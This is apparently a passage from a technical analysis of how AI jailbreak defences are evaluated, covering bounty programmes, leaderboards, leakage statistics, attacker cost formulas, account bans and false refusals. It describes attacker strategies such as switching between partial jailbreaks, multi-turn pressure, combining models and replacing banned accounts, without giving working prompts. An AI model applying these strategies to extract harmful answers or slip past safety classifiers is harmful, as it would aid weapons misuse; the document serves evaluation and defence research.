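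An attacker can also receive part of an answer before it is blocked, because the output classifier checks the answer while the model is writing it. If a filter cuts off the bakery's chatbot after it has given the amounts of flour and water, the customer still has those amounts. In one automated analysis, Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point, and they acknowledge that this may underestimate the success rate. Testers can avoid both problems by grading exactly the text that reached the user.

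### A separate automated test

Sharma and colleagues also tested improved classifiers automatically, using ten requests about chemical weapons and 5,681 jailbreak attempts of kinds they had kept out of the training data. The classifiers reduced the share of attempts that got harmful answers from 86% to below 5%. Anthropic gives the lower figure as 4.4%, which is about 250 attempts. No single way of transforming the requests got all ten answered, but this result doesn't rule out one that worked on nine.

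These figures are not comparable with the bounty results. The 86% is high partly because Sharma and colleagues dropped attempts that failed on a helpful-only model. The attempts were also fixed in advance, while bounty participants could change theirs after each refusal. The system was more lenient than the one in the bounty, refusing only 0.38 percentage points more of ordinary traffic than the model without classifiers. Sharma and colleagues set the classifiers' thresholds partly by how many attacks from the same collection they caught, which may make the result slightly optimistic.

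### Four versions of Anthropic's safeguard

In a 2026 study, Cunningham and colleagues ran similar bounty programmes against four systems, with eight requests and top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. The last-generation system had separate classifiers for messages and answers. The exchange classifier assessed each answer together with the message that prompted it. The two-stage system used a classifier that needed little compute to check everything and a stronger one to check anything that looked suspicious. The production system replaced the first classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on the model's internal activity.

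All four refused less than 0.1% of ordinary traffic, so these results come from settings that a company could actually use.

The main measure was the number of high-risk vulnerabilities per query. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got at least six of the eight requests answered in half detail. The table gives rates per million queries, with intervals calculated from the published counts.

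| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per million | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Two-stage | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Production | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

The intervals assume that attackers find vulnerabilities independently and at a constant rate. If a test of a given size would produce m vulnerabilities on average, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of finding exactly k:

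P(k) = e⁻ᵐ mᵏ / k!

The test of the production system found one vulnerability in 198,000 queries (k = 1). The upper end of the interval is the expected number of vulnerabilities, m, at which the chance of finding one or none is 2.5%. Solving e⁻ᵐ(1 + m) = 0.025 gives m = 5.57, or 28.1 vulnerabilities per million queries. The lower end is the value of m at which the chance of finding at least one is 2.5%.

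All four intervals include every rate from 10.0 to 20.5 per million, so the four systems could be equally vulnerable. Overlapping intervals do not rule out a real difference, but comparing the production system directly with the last generation is also inconclusive. If both had the same true rate, the production system would account for at most one of their 14 combined vulnerabilities about 15% of the time. One more discovery in the production system would have raised its rate to 10.1 per million and moved it from first place to third.

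According to Anthropic's summary, the exchange classifier cut successful jailbreaks by more than half. That claim rests on a comparison with only two vulnerabilities on one side. If the classifier had no effect, a gap at least this large in the same direction would arise by chance about 25% of the time.

The counts give some evidence that the three newer systems as a group are better than the last generation, but not enough to rank the three. Together, the newer systems had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the last generation. If they were no better, a gap at least this large in their favour would occur about 4.5% of the time.

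The real uncertainty is greater than these calculations suggest. The Poisson formula assumes that discoveries are independent, but one person may find several related vulnerabilities. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the programme rules for the two-stage and production systems, replacing four of the eight requests, giving participants sample requests with grading rubrics, and raising the top reward. The systems protected different models, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

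### Universal jailbreaks and smaller leaks in the 2026 tests

Four attacks got the last-generation system to answer all eight requests in half detail. Their creators reported that each took an average of 27 hours to find. One attack did the same against the exchange classifier and took 100 hours to find.

Participants in the two-stage system's bounty programme made 569,000 queries, but none of their attacks got all eight requests answered with a level of detail similar to an unprotected model's. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts working outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools.

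Participants testing the production system found no universal jailbreak in an estimated 1,736 hours. This result is less reassuring because they sent only about a third as many queries as the two-stage system's participants, and Cunningham and colleagues give no results from outside experts for the production system.

They also do not report how many attacks worked on each request, but their counts set a minimum for any-attack coverage, the share of requests that at least one attack answered. At half detail, this coverage was 100% for the last-generation and exchange systems, because in each a single attack answered every request. It was at least 75% for the production system, whose one high-risk vulnerability covered at least six of the eight requests. The count does not show whether a narrower attack answered the rest.

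Participants also had less reason to report narrow attacks in the two later programmes. Cunningham and colleagues increased the rewards for universal jailbreaks and reduced them for attacks that answered fewer requests. The change was sensible for finding universal jailbreaks, but it may have left more of the smaller leaks unreported.

The answers that got through may have been poor. Cunningham and colleagues used GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, to test two attacks of the kinds that had beaten the last generation of safeguards. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% without an attack, 49% under the first attack and 32.3% under the second. Guessing would score 25%, so the second attack left the model little better than chance. Because the two scores differ so much, testers can't assume that every attack reduces accuracy by the same amount.

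### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In July 2026, Timm and colleagues tested four companies' leading models against the same 1,500 attacks. They built the attacks from 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources. A program combined techniques at random for 1,000 of the attacks, and one experienced tester chose the combinations for the other 500. Each attack went through the screening described earlier, from eight requests per domain up to the full 72. An attack counted as universal if it reached the 75% threshold in at least one domain.

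| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

This ranking is much firmer than the one in Anthropic's study because the 95% intervals for the random attacks, 5.0% to 8.0% for Grok and 1.1% to 2.8% for Gemini, do not overlap. Two older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had no universal jailbreaks.

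The totals hide large differences between domains. Random search found no universal jailbreak for biological weapons on any of the four models. Experts had found ten in that domain against Grok 4.3 but none against Grok 4.5, although the newer model did about as badly or worse in the other four domains. Even so, Grok 4.5 had answered one of the 36 technical biology requests in the baseline test, which used no attack, and a count of universal jailbreaks would miss that answer.

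### How FAR.AI estimates the cost of a jailbreak

Timm and colleagues also estimate what an attacker would have to spend to find one universal jailbreak. They imagine someone who takes attacks from the pool in random order, screens each one on a few requests and gives the survivors a longer test. In simplified notation, the formula is:

cost = c × [K₁ + s(K − K₁)] × (V/W) × R

| Term | Meaning | Illustrative value |
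|---|---|---|
| c | Average price of one attempt | $0.05 |
| K₁ | Attempts in the quick screen | 8 |
| K | Attempts needed to confirm that an attack is universal | 103 |
| s | Average chance that an attack passes the screen | 10% |
| V | Number of attacks in the pool | 1,000 |
| W | Each attack's chance of passing both tests, added up over the pool | 25 |
| R | Correction for attacks that resemble each other | 1.2 |

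The part in square brackets is the average number of attempts per attack. Every attack gets eight attempts, and the 10% that pass the screen get another 95, for an average of 17.5. V/W is the number of attacks the attacker expects to try before one passes both tests, here 40. The cost is therefore $0.05 × 17.5 × 40 × 1.2, or $42.

R is the most doubtful term. Timm and colleagues argue that ten variations on one idea expose a model less than ten unrelated attacks, so they raise the cost when the successful attacks share many techniques. This adjustment is a reasonable way to describe how varied a model's weaknesses are, but someone who draws attacks at random from a fixed pool needs the same number of draws on average whether or not the successful ones are alike.

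The published estimates by domain are:

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | >$14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | >$14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |

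FAR.AI's publicity uses a simpler figure, the amount spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found, which is $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. The two methods give different answers about where Grok is weakest. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* lists cyberattacks as Grok's cheapest domain, at $24, but by the formula they are the most expensive of the four domains in which random search succeeded. The simple average counts near-duplicates in full and leaves out the extra cost of confirming that an attack is reliable.

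### What ">$14,200" means

When a test finds no universal jailbreak, W is close to zero and the formula gives an almost infinite cost. Timm and colleagues therefore replace W with −ln(0.05), or about 3, which is the same 95% upper bound used in the earlier calculation for zero successes. If none of 1,000 random attacks is a universal jailbreak, at most about one in 333 attacks of that kind is likely to be universal. An attacker would then have to try at least 333 attacks on average to find one, and multiplying that number by the cost of testing each attack gives the lower bound on the total cost.

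Timm and colleagues claim 95% confidence that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200. This claim is too strong, because $14,200 is a lower bound on average spending and a lucky attacker could spend less. Even if only one attack in 333 is universal, someone who tries 33 has nearly a 10% chance of finding one, at about a tenth of the average cost.

The size of the bound is also hard to reconcile with the formula. Against a model that resists nearly every attack, an attacker who uses the quick screen makes about eight attempts per attack, and one who skips it makes 103. Their costs should differ by a factor of about 13, but Timm and colleagues give $14,200 for both. If that figure is right for the attacker who skips the screen, the bound for the one who uses it would be about $1,100, unless the calculation includes some further assumption.

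The ranking of the models would stay the same, but for chemical weapons, the demonstrated gap between Grok 4.5 and the two strongest models would be about elevenfold instead of more than a hundredfold. The true gap could still be far larger, because no one knows whether the pool contains a universal jailbreak for those two models.

The estimate also covers only fixed attacks. Timm and colleagues left out methods that repeatedly adjust an attack in response to the model's replies, because running them against so many requests would cost too much. They note that these methods can be especially effective against the best-defended models.

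### What the screening leaves out

FAR.AI's screens drop most attacks that work on only some requests. The table shows the chance that an attack passes them, assuming it succeeds or fails independently on each request.

| Share of requests the attack works on | Passes the first screen | Passes both screens |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | Almost 0% |
| 25% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 40% | 41% | 9% |
| 50% | 64% | 37% |
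| 75% | 97% | 97% |

An attack that works on half of all requests has a reasonable chance of reaching the final test, but almost no chance of succeeding there on 54 of 72 requests. Timm and colleagues also give no weight in the cost formula to attacks that work on half of the requests or fewer.

Suppose one model refuses every request, and a second model can be broken by each of the 1,500 attacks, but only on a quarter of the requests, which differs from attack to attack. Both models would almost certainly have no universal jailbreaks and a cost above $14,200, yet an attacker could get the second to answer nearly every request by switching attacks.

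In FAR.AI's baseline test, GPT-5.6 Sol answered one of the 36 technical requests about cyberattacks without any jailbreak. FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), says in its opening lines that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "did not fail once", which is true only of universal jailbreaks.

The best published evidence of harmful output short of a universal jailbreak is a chart of average success rates by model and domain. Timm and colleagues write that expert guidance raised the average for every model. If so, even the two strongest models gave some answers that the graders counted as harmful, since an average can't rise unless at least one attempt succeeds. In the chart's caption, however, they report the increase only for the models that had universal jailbreaks.

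Someone would have to read the flagged answers to know whether the strongest models gave any harmful information. When FAR.AI checked its graders, they wrongly flagged two of 100 harmless answers from GPT-5.5. At that rate, grading mistakes alone would produce an average success rate of 2%.

The average also cannot show which requests leaked, though the complete records from the first screen could, at least for the eight requests used in each domain.

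### Tests of persistent attackers

The UK government's AI Security Institute measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. In his talk, Davies reported that they had found one in every system they tested. Finding one took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Over six months, the time needed for some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours. These results suggest that when a safeguard has no known universal jailbreak, experts may not have searched long enough to find one.

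The time experts take to find a universal jailbreak is a useful measure of effort, but it leaves out the harmful answers they obtain before finding one. An expert might get three requests answered in the first hour and need six more hours to find an attack that works on every request in the test. Recording when each request was first answered would capture both the early answers and the time to a universal jailbreak.

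Cisco, a networking and security company, measured how often attacks succeeded instead of counting universal jailbreaks. It compared single-message attacks with attacks spread over a conversation on 15 closed models, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). Cisco's *proprietary problems* gives exact rates for two of them. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 2.19% of the time with single messages and 11.16% with conversations. For GPT-5.4, the rates were 2.74% and 24.68%. Both are earlier models from the companies that did best in FAR.AI's test. The two tests used different models and attacks, so Cisco's rates do not show how much harmful output Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol still produces.

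Small changes in the test can have large effects on the results. The success rate of attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast in conversations was about 45 percentage points lower with its reasoning mode on. Three Amazon models resisted attacks better in conversations than on single messages, which is surprising because an attacker in a conversation can always begin with the single message that works. The two parts of the test may have used different requests or attacks, in which case the difference between their rates does not measure the effect of persistence alone.

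More recent models seem to have a similar weakness. iAfrica reports that a tracker from the AI safety company Gray Swan showed that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

### Measuring both in one exercise

A tester can find universal jailbreaks and measure leakage at the same time by changing how the first screen assigns requests. Suppose there are 1,500 attacks and 72 requests in a domain. FAR.AI's method tries every attack on the same eight requests, which takes 12,000 attempts and leaves the other 64 requests untested. The tester could instead try each attack on its own random set of eight, with every request used equally often. This also takes 12,000 attempts, but it tests each request with about 167 attacks. If 2% of attacks work on a particular request, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the 167 will succeed.

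The disadvantage is that some attacks will get a harder set of eight requests than others. Giving another eight requests to every attack that narrowly fails would make the screen less likely to drop a universal jailbreak by bad luck. The tester then tries each surviving attack on all the requests not yet used to test it, and uses only those results to decide which attacks are universal.

The leakage figures should come from the first 12,000 attempts. Later attempts involve only the strongest attacks, so including them would raise the average success rate. The tester should also send every request without an attack, the same number of times, to find out how many answers never needed one.

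Next, people should attack the same system for a fixed number of hours. A bounty programme can offer one prize for a universal jailbreak and another for the first full answer to each request, so that participants have a reason to report both. At least some of the attackers should be experts with automated tools, given what the bounty participants missed in Anthropic's two-stage system. The tester should log every query, including those that participants don't submit, and grade a random sample.

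The system must keep the same settings throughout, and the tester should measure false refusals at those settings. Otherwise a developer could report leakage from a strict version and false refusals from a lenient one.

Experts should read the answers that got through and judge how much each would help an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum's draft rating system, as Tom's Hardware describes it, gives a jailbreak two scores from zero to three, one for how much capability it adds and one for how many kinds of task it works on. A jailbreak that works on only one request can therefore score zero for breadth and three for capability.

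The table shows what a report on one domain might contain if the 1,500 attacks were a random sample and none proved universal.

| Result | Example |
|---|---|
| Universal attacks | 0 of 1,500 (upper bound 0.2%) |
| Requests answered plainly, 167 attempts each | 1 of 72 |
| Requests answered under at least one of about 167 attacks | 12 of 72 (17%, interval 10% to 27%) |
| Successful attacks on each answered request | From 1 to 40 |
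| Answered requests that experts rated serious | 5 of 12 |
| Further requests answered by people in 500 hours | 6, two of them serious |
| Universal jailbreaks found by people in 500 hours | 0 |
| False refusals on ordinary traffic | 0.05% |

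## Weighing leakage against the fall in universal success

A defence with no known universal jailbreak may still leak harmful answers to 12 of 72 requests. How bad that is depends on what someone could do with those 12 answers and how much blocking them would burden legitimate users.

### Why developers stop universal jailbreaks first

Sharma and colleagues argue that a model greatly helps a novice with a weapon only if its answers are reliable and detailed and cover nearly all the steps where the novice needs guidance. A universal jailbreak meets all three conditions, but a handful of leaked answers seldom does.

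They illustrate this with a model of a process in which every one of N steps must succeed. A novice completes a step 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer, 50% of the time with a half-detailed one and 5% of the time otherwise. An unprotected AI model gives full detail at every step, so the novice completes the process with probability 0.95ᴺ. For the protected system, they borrow the results of their most successful tester and assume full detail on 60% of steps and half detail on the rest. The chance of completing one step is then:

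0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

| Steps | Unprotected | Protected | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 77% | 1.2-fold |
| 5 | 77% | 27% | 2.9-fold |
| 10 | 60% | 7.3% | 8-fold |
| 20 | 36% | 0.5% | 67-fold |
| 50 | 7.7% | 0.0002% | 36,000-fold |

Sharma and colleagues describe the reduction for 50 steps as five powers of ten, which rounds up the 36,000. They present the model as an illustration, not an estimate. They think real attackers would get less than 60%, partly because their testers received feedback and the grading had flaws.

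Most of the remaining risk in this model comes from partial answers, so a tester who counted only full answers would miss it. If a half-detailed answer were no more useful than a refusal, the chance of completing each step would be 59%, and the chance of completing all ten would be 0.5% instead of 7.3%.

The table also compares the protected system with an unprotected one rather than with no AI model. Without a model, a novice who succeeds at each step 5% of the time has practically no chance of completing ten steps. Compared with that, a 7.3% chance is a very large increase, even though the safeguards have cut the risk eightfold.

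### How much depends on the assumptions

A simpler version of the model makes the assumptions easier to test. Suppose a task has ten steps, each needs a full answer, and the attacker has an independent 60% chance of getting each one. The chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Chance of getting all ten answers |
|---|---|
| Ten independent steps at 60% each | 0.6% |
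| 60% of attackers have a universal jailbreak and the rest get nothing | 60% |
| Nine steps at 66% and one at 6% | 0.14% |
| Three independent tries at each step | 52% |
| Other sources supply seven of the ten answers | 22% |

The second row is the best argument for stopping universal jailbreaks first. Average leakage is 60% in both of the first two rows, but attackers are a hundred times as likely to get all ten answers when the successes go to the same people.

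Unequal difficulty between steps helps the defender, because one very hard step can hold up the whole task even if the average leakage stays the same. Anthropic's first bounty programme showed that real questions vary widely in difficulty. But a hard step gives no protection if the attacker can find the answer elsewhere.

Retries appear to remove most of the protection, though the 52% is probably too high. The 60% figure already combines all the reports from one persistent tester, so further tries at the unanswered questions might gain little. A novice would also have to recognise which of several answers was right. However, Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a non-expert could recover from some mistakes by asking follow-up questions, which their model does not allow.

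The last row may matter most in practice, because an attacker who can get seven answers from textbooks, acquaintances or another AI model needs only three from the protected model.

### When a few answers are enough

Some people can do harm with a single answer. A stalker may need only an address. A chemist stuck on one step of a procedure needs only that step, and can tell whether the answer makes sense. If the model leaks each answer 60% of the time, these people succeed 60% of the time, even if no single attack works across the domain.

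Attackers can also combine models. They might get the easy steps from an open model with weak safeguards and the hard ones from a more capable, protected system. Combining two protected models can also help them. If each independently answers 60% of the steps, an attacker who uses both gets all ten answers 17% of the time, compared with 0.6% from either one alone. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) allows for this by letting testers use other AI models, along with anything else a real novice could use.

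The table sorts threats by the number of answers they require, again assuming that each answer leaks independently 60% of the time.

| Answers needed | Example | Chance of getting them | Most useful measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A stalker looking for an address | 60% | Leakage on that request, weighted by severity |
| 3 | A specialist missing part of a procedure | 22% | Leakage on the hardest steps |
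| 10 | A novice who needs help throughout | 0.6% | Best-single-attack coverage, and the time needed to collect the answers separately |

People who prioritise universal jailbreaks and people who worry about leakage can agree on this arithmetic, but they differ over which attackers are more dangerous. There are far more novices than specialists, and a universal jailbreak could help any novice. But a specialist starts much closer to success, so one leaked answer may do more to change the outcome.

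### What happens when the provider bans attackers

Account bans can change which defence is better. Under defence A, described earlier, each of five attacks works on a different two of the ten requests. Under defence B, one attack works on eight requests and the other four never work.

Suppose an attacker knows all five attacks but not which ones work. They start with request 1 and try the attacks in random order until one succeeds, then move on to the next request. Each failed try has a 10% chance of getting them permanently banned.

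Under B, the working attack is equally likely to be the first, second, third, fourth or fifth one they try, so they make between zero and four failed tries before finding it. The chance of finding it before a ban is:

(1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴) / 5 = 0.82

Once they have found it, they can use it on all eight requests without another failure. Under A, they have to search again for each request, so the chance of collecting all ten answers is 0.82¹⁰, or about 14%. This assumes they notice no pattern in which attacks work on which requests.

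| What the attacker wants | Chance under A | Chance under B |
|---|---|---|
| One particular answer, equally likely to be any of the ten | 82% | 66% |
| At least eight answers | 20% | 82% |
| All ten answers | 14% | 0% |

In the first row, the attacker goes straight to the request they care about. B does slightly better there because two of its requests never get an answer. A does much better against an attacker who needs eight answers, because every new answer means more failed tries and more chances of a ban.

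That advantage depends on how likely a failed try is to lead to a ban. If the chance is 1% instead of 10%, an attacker collects all ten answers about 82% of the time under A, and eight answers 98% of the time under B.

The comparison between A and B also depends on how hard it is to open a new account. Under A, an attacker can expect 20 failures while collecting all ten answers, which would lead to about two bans. If new accounts are free, the attacker can replace the banned ones and get all ten answers under A, compared with eight under B, so A's only remaining benefit is that the attack takes longer. If identity checks meant that each new account took three weeks to get, A would delay the attacker by about six weeks on average.

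### From test results to expected harm

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes between arguing that a model lacks dangerous abilities and arguing that safeguards prevent misuse. Leakage matters only to the argument about safeguards. Clymer and colleagues work through an example of that argument, in which a developer must show that the expected harm from an AI assistant stays below a set limit.

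Experts write a representative set of harmful requests. Testers then try to get the model to answer them, and the developer records how many answers each tester has obtained after each hour of work. Testers can take the requests in any order and combine parts of several replies. A grader scores each result from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as the unprotected model's answer.

The developer measures bans separately, because constantly suspending the testers would waste their time and make the results erratic. Instead, the system notifies testers when it would have banned them and adds time to their total. A second team works out how much time to add by measuring how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts adjust the figure for illegal methods the team could not try.

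An uplift model converts these times into expected harm:

expected harm per year = a × D × average of p(t)

Here a is the number of attempts each year, D is the average damage from a successful one, and p(t) is the chance that someone who spends time t on an attempt succeeds. The average covers everyone who tries, since some give up sooner than others. Safeguards lower p(t) by using up the attacker's time:

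p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

Someone who makes Q requests a day takes r/Q days to use r answers from an unprotected model. With safeguards, they need another E(r) days to obtain those answers, and only then have the same chance of success. The uplift is the expected harm with the protected assistant minus the expected harm with no assistant. (The paper's printed formula for the harm with no assistant uses the curve for the unprotected one, apparently by mistake.)

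Suppose ten rivals a year try to copy the bakery's loaf. Each gives up after 30 days, and each success costs the bakery $50,000. Without the chatbot, 5% of them succeed. If they ask an unprotected chatbot one question a day, 60% succeed. If each answer takes two extra days to obtain, a rival gets only ten answers in 30 days, and their chance of success falls to that of someone who has used the unprotected chatbot for ten days, say 20%.

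| Chatbot | Answers in 30 days | Chance of success | Expected loss per year | Loss added by the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5% | $25,000 | $0 |
| Unprotected | 30 | 60% | $300,000 | $275,000 |
| Two extra days per answer | 10 | 20% | $100,000 | $75,000 |
| Five extra days per answer | 5 | 8% | $40,000 | $15,000 |

If the bakery can accept an added loss of $50,000 a year, it should not release the chatbot until each answer takes more than two extra days to get.

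This method measures universal jailbreaks and leakage on the same scale, because both affect how many answers an attacker has after a given time. Suppose one defence has a universal jailbreak that takes 20 days to find, after which the attacker gets answers without further work. Another has no universal jailbreak, but an attacker can get any single answer with two days of work. In both cases, the attacker spends a day using each answer.

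| Days the attacker will spend | Answers with the universal jailbreak | Answers obtained one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 5 |
| 30 | 10 | 10 |
| 60 | 40 | 20 |

The defence that has a universal jailbreak is better against people who give up early and worse against those who persist. It is also weaker if someone publishes an attack, which the table doesn't account for. Publishing the universal jailbreak saves every other attacker the 20 days, while publishing an attack that works on one request saves them only two.

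Clymer and colleagues simulate what happens when a universal jailbreak suddenly becomes available. In their example, the yearly risk takes three months to pass the limit, because novices need time to finish what they have started. A developer who promises to fix the problem or restrict access within one month would therefore act in time. But the three months come from made-up inputs, and the reasoning doesn't apply to harm that takes only a few days. Clymer and colleagues leave these fast threats as an open problem, and say the whole argument is difficult to make when a few requests can cause significant harm.

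The example covers only novices with less than $30,000 to spend. It also counts answers without distinguishing between them. Letting testers start with the easiest requests overstates the danger from a novice, who would need answers to the hard ones too. But the count could understate the danger from a specialist, because the one answer they need would register as very little progress. Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain inputs and accept that some of its assumptions are false, although a developer can choose cautious values.

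The UK AI Security Institute asks developers to settle such questions before testing. Its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* has five steps: state what the safeguards must achieve, describe them, gather evidence, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The requirement should name the attackers it covers. A system that leaks on 12 of 72 requests may meet the requirement that no novice can get help with most of the procedure, but it fails the requirement that nobody can get help with any step.

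The AI Security Institute introduces the example safety case in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* as one possible path, and expects some developers to need stricter limits. The institute sets no limit itself, so each developer still has to decide how much expected harm is acceptable.

### Weighting failures by severity

Expected harm also depends on what the leaked answers contain. OpenAI began to train for this with GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a method that judges the model's answer instead of the user's apparent intent. During training, each answer earns a reward:

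reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A severe violation scores 0 for safety, so it gets no reward however helpful it is. A safe answer that explains the subject in general terms can still get a good reward, which a bare refusal usually cannot. But a fully helpful answer with a minor violation, scored 0.7 for safety, gets a higher reward than a perfectly safe answer scored 0.5 for helpfulness, so a model trained this way may still fail, but in less harmful ways.

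Yuan and colleagues had a model rate the harm of each unsafe answer as negligible, low, moderate or high, based on how bad the outcome could be and how likely it was. They used 620 prompts related to biological risks, some of them harmless. For GPT-5 Thinking, 3.7% of the unsafe answers were high in harm and 11.0% were moderate, a total of 14.7%. For o3, an earlier model trained to refuse, the total was 42.7%.

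These are shares of the unsafe answers, not of all answers. If 5% of one model's answers were unsafe and 14.7% of those were moderate or high in harm, the overall rate would be 0.7%. If 10% of the other model's answers were unsafe and 42.7% of those were moderate or high in harm, its overall rate would be 4.3%. Publishing only the shares or only the number of unsafe answers would hide part of this difference.

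GPT-5 and o3 differ in many ways besides this training, so Yuan and colleagues also trained two smaller models that differed only in the safety method. The two were about equally safe on the biology prompts, but the unsafe answers from the model trained with the new method were less severe. Human reviewers judged answers to 2,000 other prompts without seeing OpenAI's policy, and rated a third fewer of that model's answers as clearly unsafe than of the other's. These prompts came from ordinary ChatGPT use, so the ratings do not measure how severe the failures would be under a determined attack.

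Combining severity levels into one score requires choosing weights, and the choice can reverse the ranking of two defences. Suppose a tester sends 1,000 harmful requests to each of two defences, G and H.

| Result | Defence G | Defence H |
|---|---|---|
| Low-harm answers | 25 | 5 |
| Moderate-harm answers | 5 | 3 |
| High-harm answers | 0 | 2 |
| Total unsafe answers | 30 | 10 |
| Score with weights of 1, 2 and 3 | 35 | 17 |
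| Score with weights of 1, 10 and 100 | 75 | 235 |

H has a third as many failures and looks better when the harm levels are weighted 1, 2 and 3. If a high-harm answer is a hundred times as bad as a low-harm one, H is about three times as dangerous. The second weighting is closer to how most people think about mass-casualty weapons, but no experiment can establish the right weights. Testers should publish the count at each harm level so that readers can apply their own weights.

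### The cost to legitimate users

A developer can reduce both leakage and the success of universal attacks by making a filter stricter, but the filter will then refuse more legitimate questions. Suppose one filter leaks 12 of 72 requests and refuses 0.05% of legitimate messages, while another leaks six and refuses 0.4%. The second filter may be better at recognising harm, or it may only be stricter. To find out, the tester can adjust both until they refuse the same share of legitimate messages, then repeat the attacks.

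In an earlier study, *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) did the reverse, removing the leakage and measuring how many ordinary requests would then be refused. They tried to stop models from helping with a single task, making a bomb, and counted an answer as harmful only if people judged that it gave usable technical detail well beyond what Wikipedia offers. For each classifier and type of attack, they found the threshold that would block every successful jailbreak. They considered a defence broken if it would refuse more than 5% of ordinary requests at that threshold.

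| Classifier | Existing jailbreaks | Automatic rewriting | Hand-written requests | Text meant to mislead the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2, full instructions | 0% | 6.5% | 18.3% | 36.5% |
| HarmBench's Llama classifier | 0% | 0.3% | 6.1% | 65.1% |
| GPT-4o with HarmBench's instructions | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 100% |
| Wang and colleagues' own | 100% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Every classifier failed against at least one type of attack. The 100% in the last row comes from one successful jailbreak among 321. Wang and colleagues' classifier had no adjustable threshold, so it could block that jailbreak only by refusing everything.

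This measure is useful for a developer who cannot tolerate a single leak, but one attack that the defence fails to block can decide the result. For most purposes, reporting the leakage at a fixed false refusal rate is more informative. The classifiers in the study are several generations old, and the cost of a strong defence has fallen considerably since.

| Safeguard | Share of traffic refused | Refusals per million |
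|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2024 prototype | 44% | 440,000 |
| Improved chemical weapons classifiers, early 2025 | 0.38% more than without them | 3,800 more |
| Last generation in the 2026 tests | 0.073% | 730 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 380 |
| Two-stage system | 0.036% | 360 |
| Production system | 0.050% | 500 |

The last four figures come from Cunningham and colleagues. They set the thresholds for most of their systems so that each would refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot use. This makes their red-teaming results easier to compare, although the refusal rates on real traffic still differ by a factor of two. Some of the refused traffic may have been harmful, so these rates are upper limits on the share wrongly refused.

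A low average rate of false refusals can also hide a high rate for a small group. If one message in 1,000 came from a chemist and all of the production system's refusals fell on those messages, the system would refuse half of them. Real refusals are unlikely to be that concentrated, but they are not spread evenly either. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers had a more noticeable effect on harmless chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than separate classifiers did. Testers should therefore measure false refusals among people who work in the domain as well as among all users.

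A vague answer, like a refusal, can fail someone with a legitimate question. When Yuan and colleagues compared two smaller models on biology prompts, the new training raised the helpfulness of safe answers by about half a point on a four-point scale, with no loss of safety. Counting only refusals could have missed this improvement.

### What developers say about non-universal jailbreaks

In a statement about access to its Fable and Mythos models, Anthropic says that probably no provider can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to non-universal jailbreaks. It adds that no tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable, and that many users had complained that Fable's safeguards were too broad.

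In a post proposing a draft framework for rating the remaining jailbreaks, Anthropic notes that some unlock only slightly undesirable behaviour while others unlock a wide range of harmful outputs. It has also invited security researchers to report possible cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 for review.

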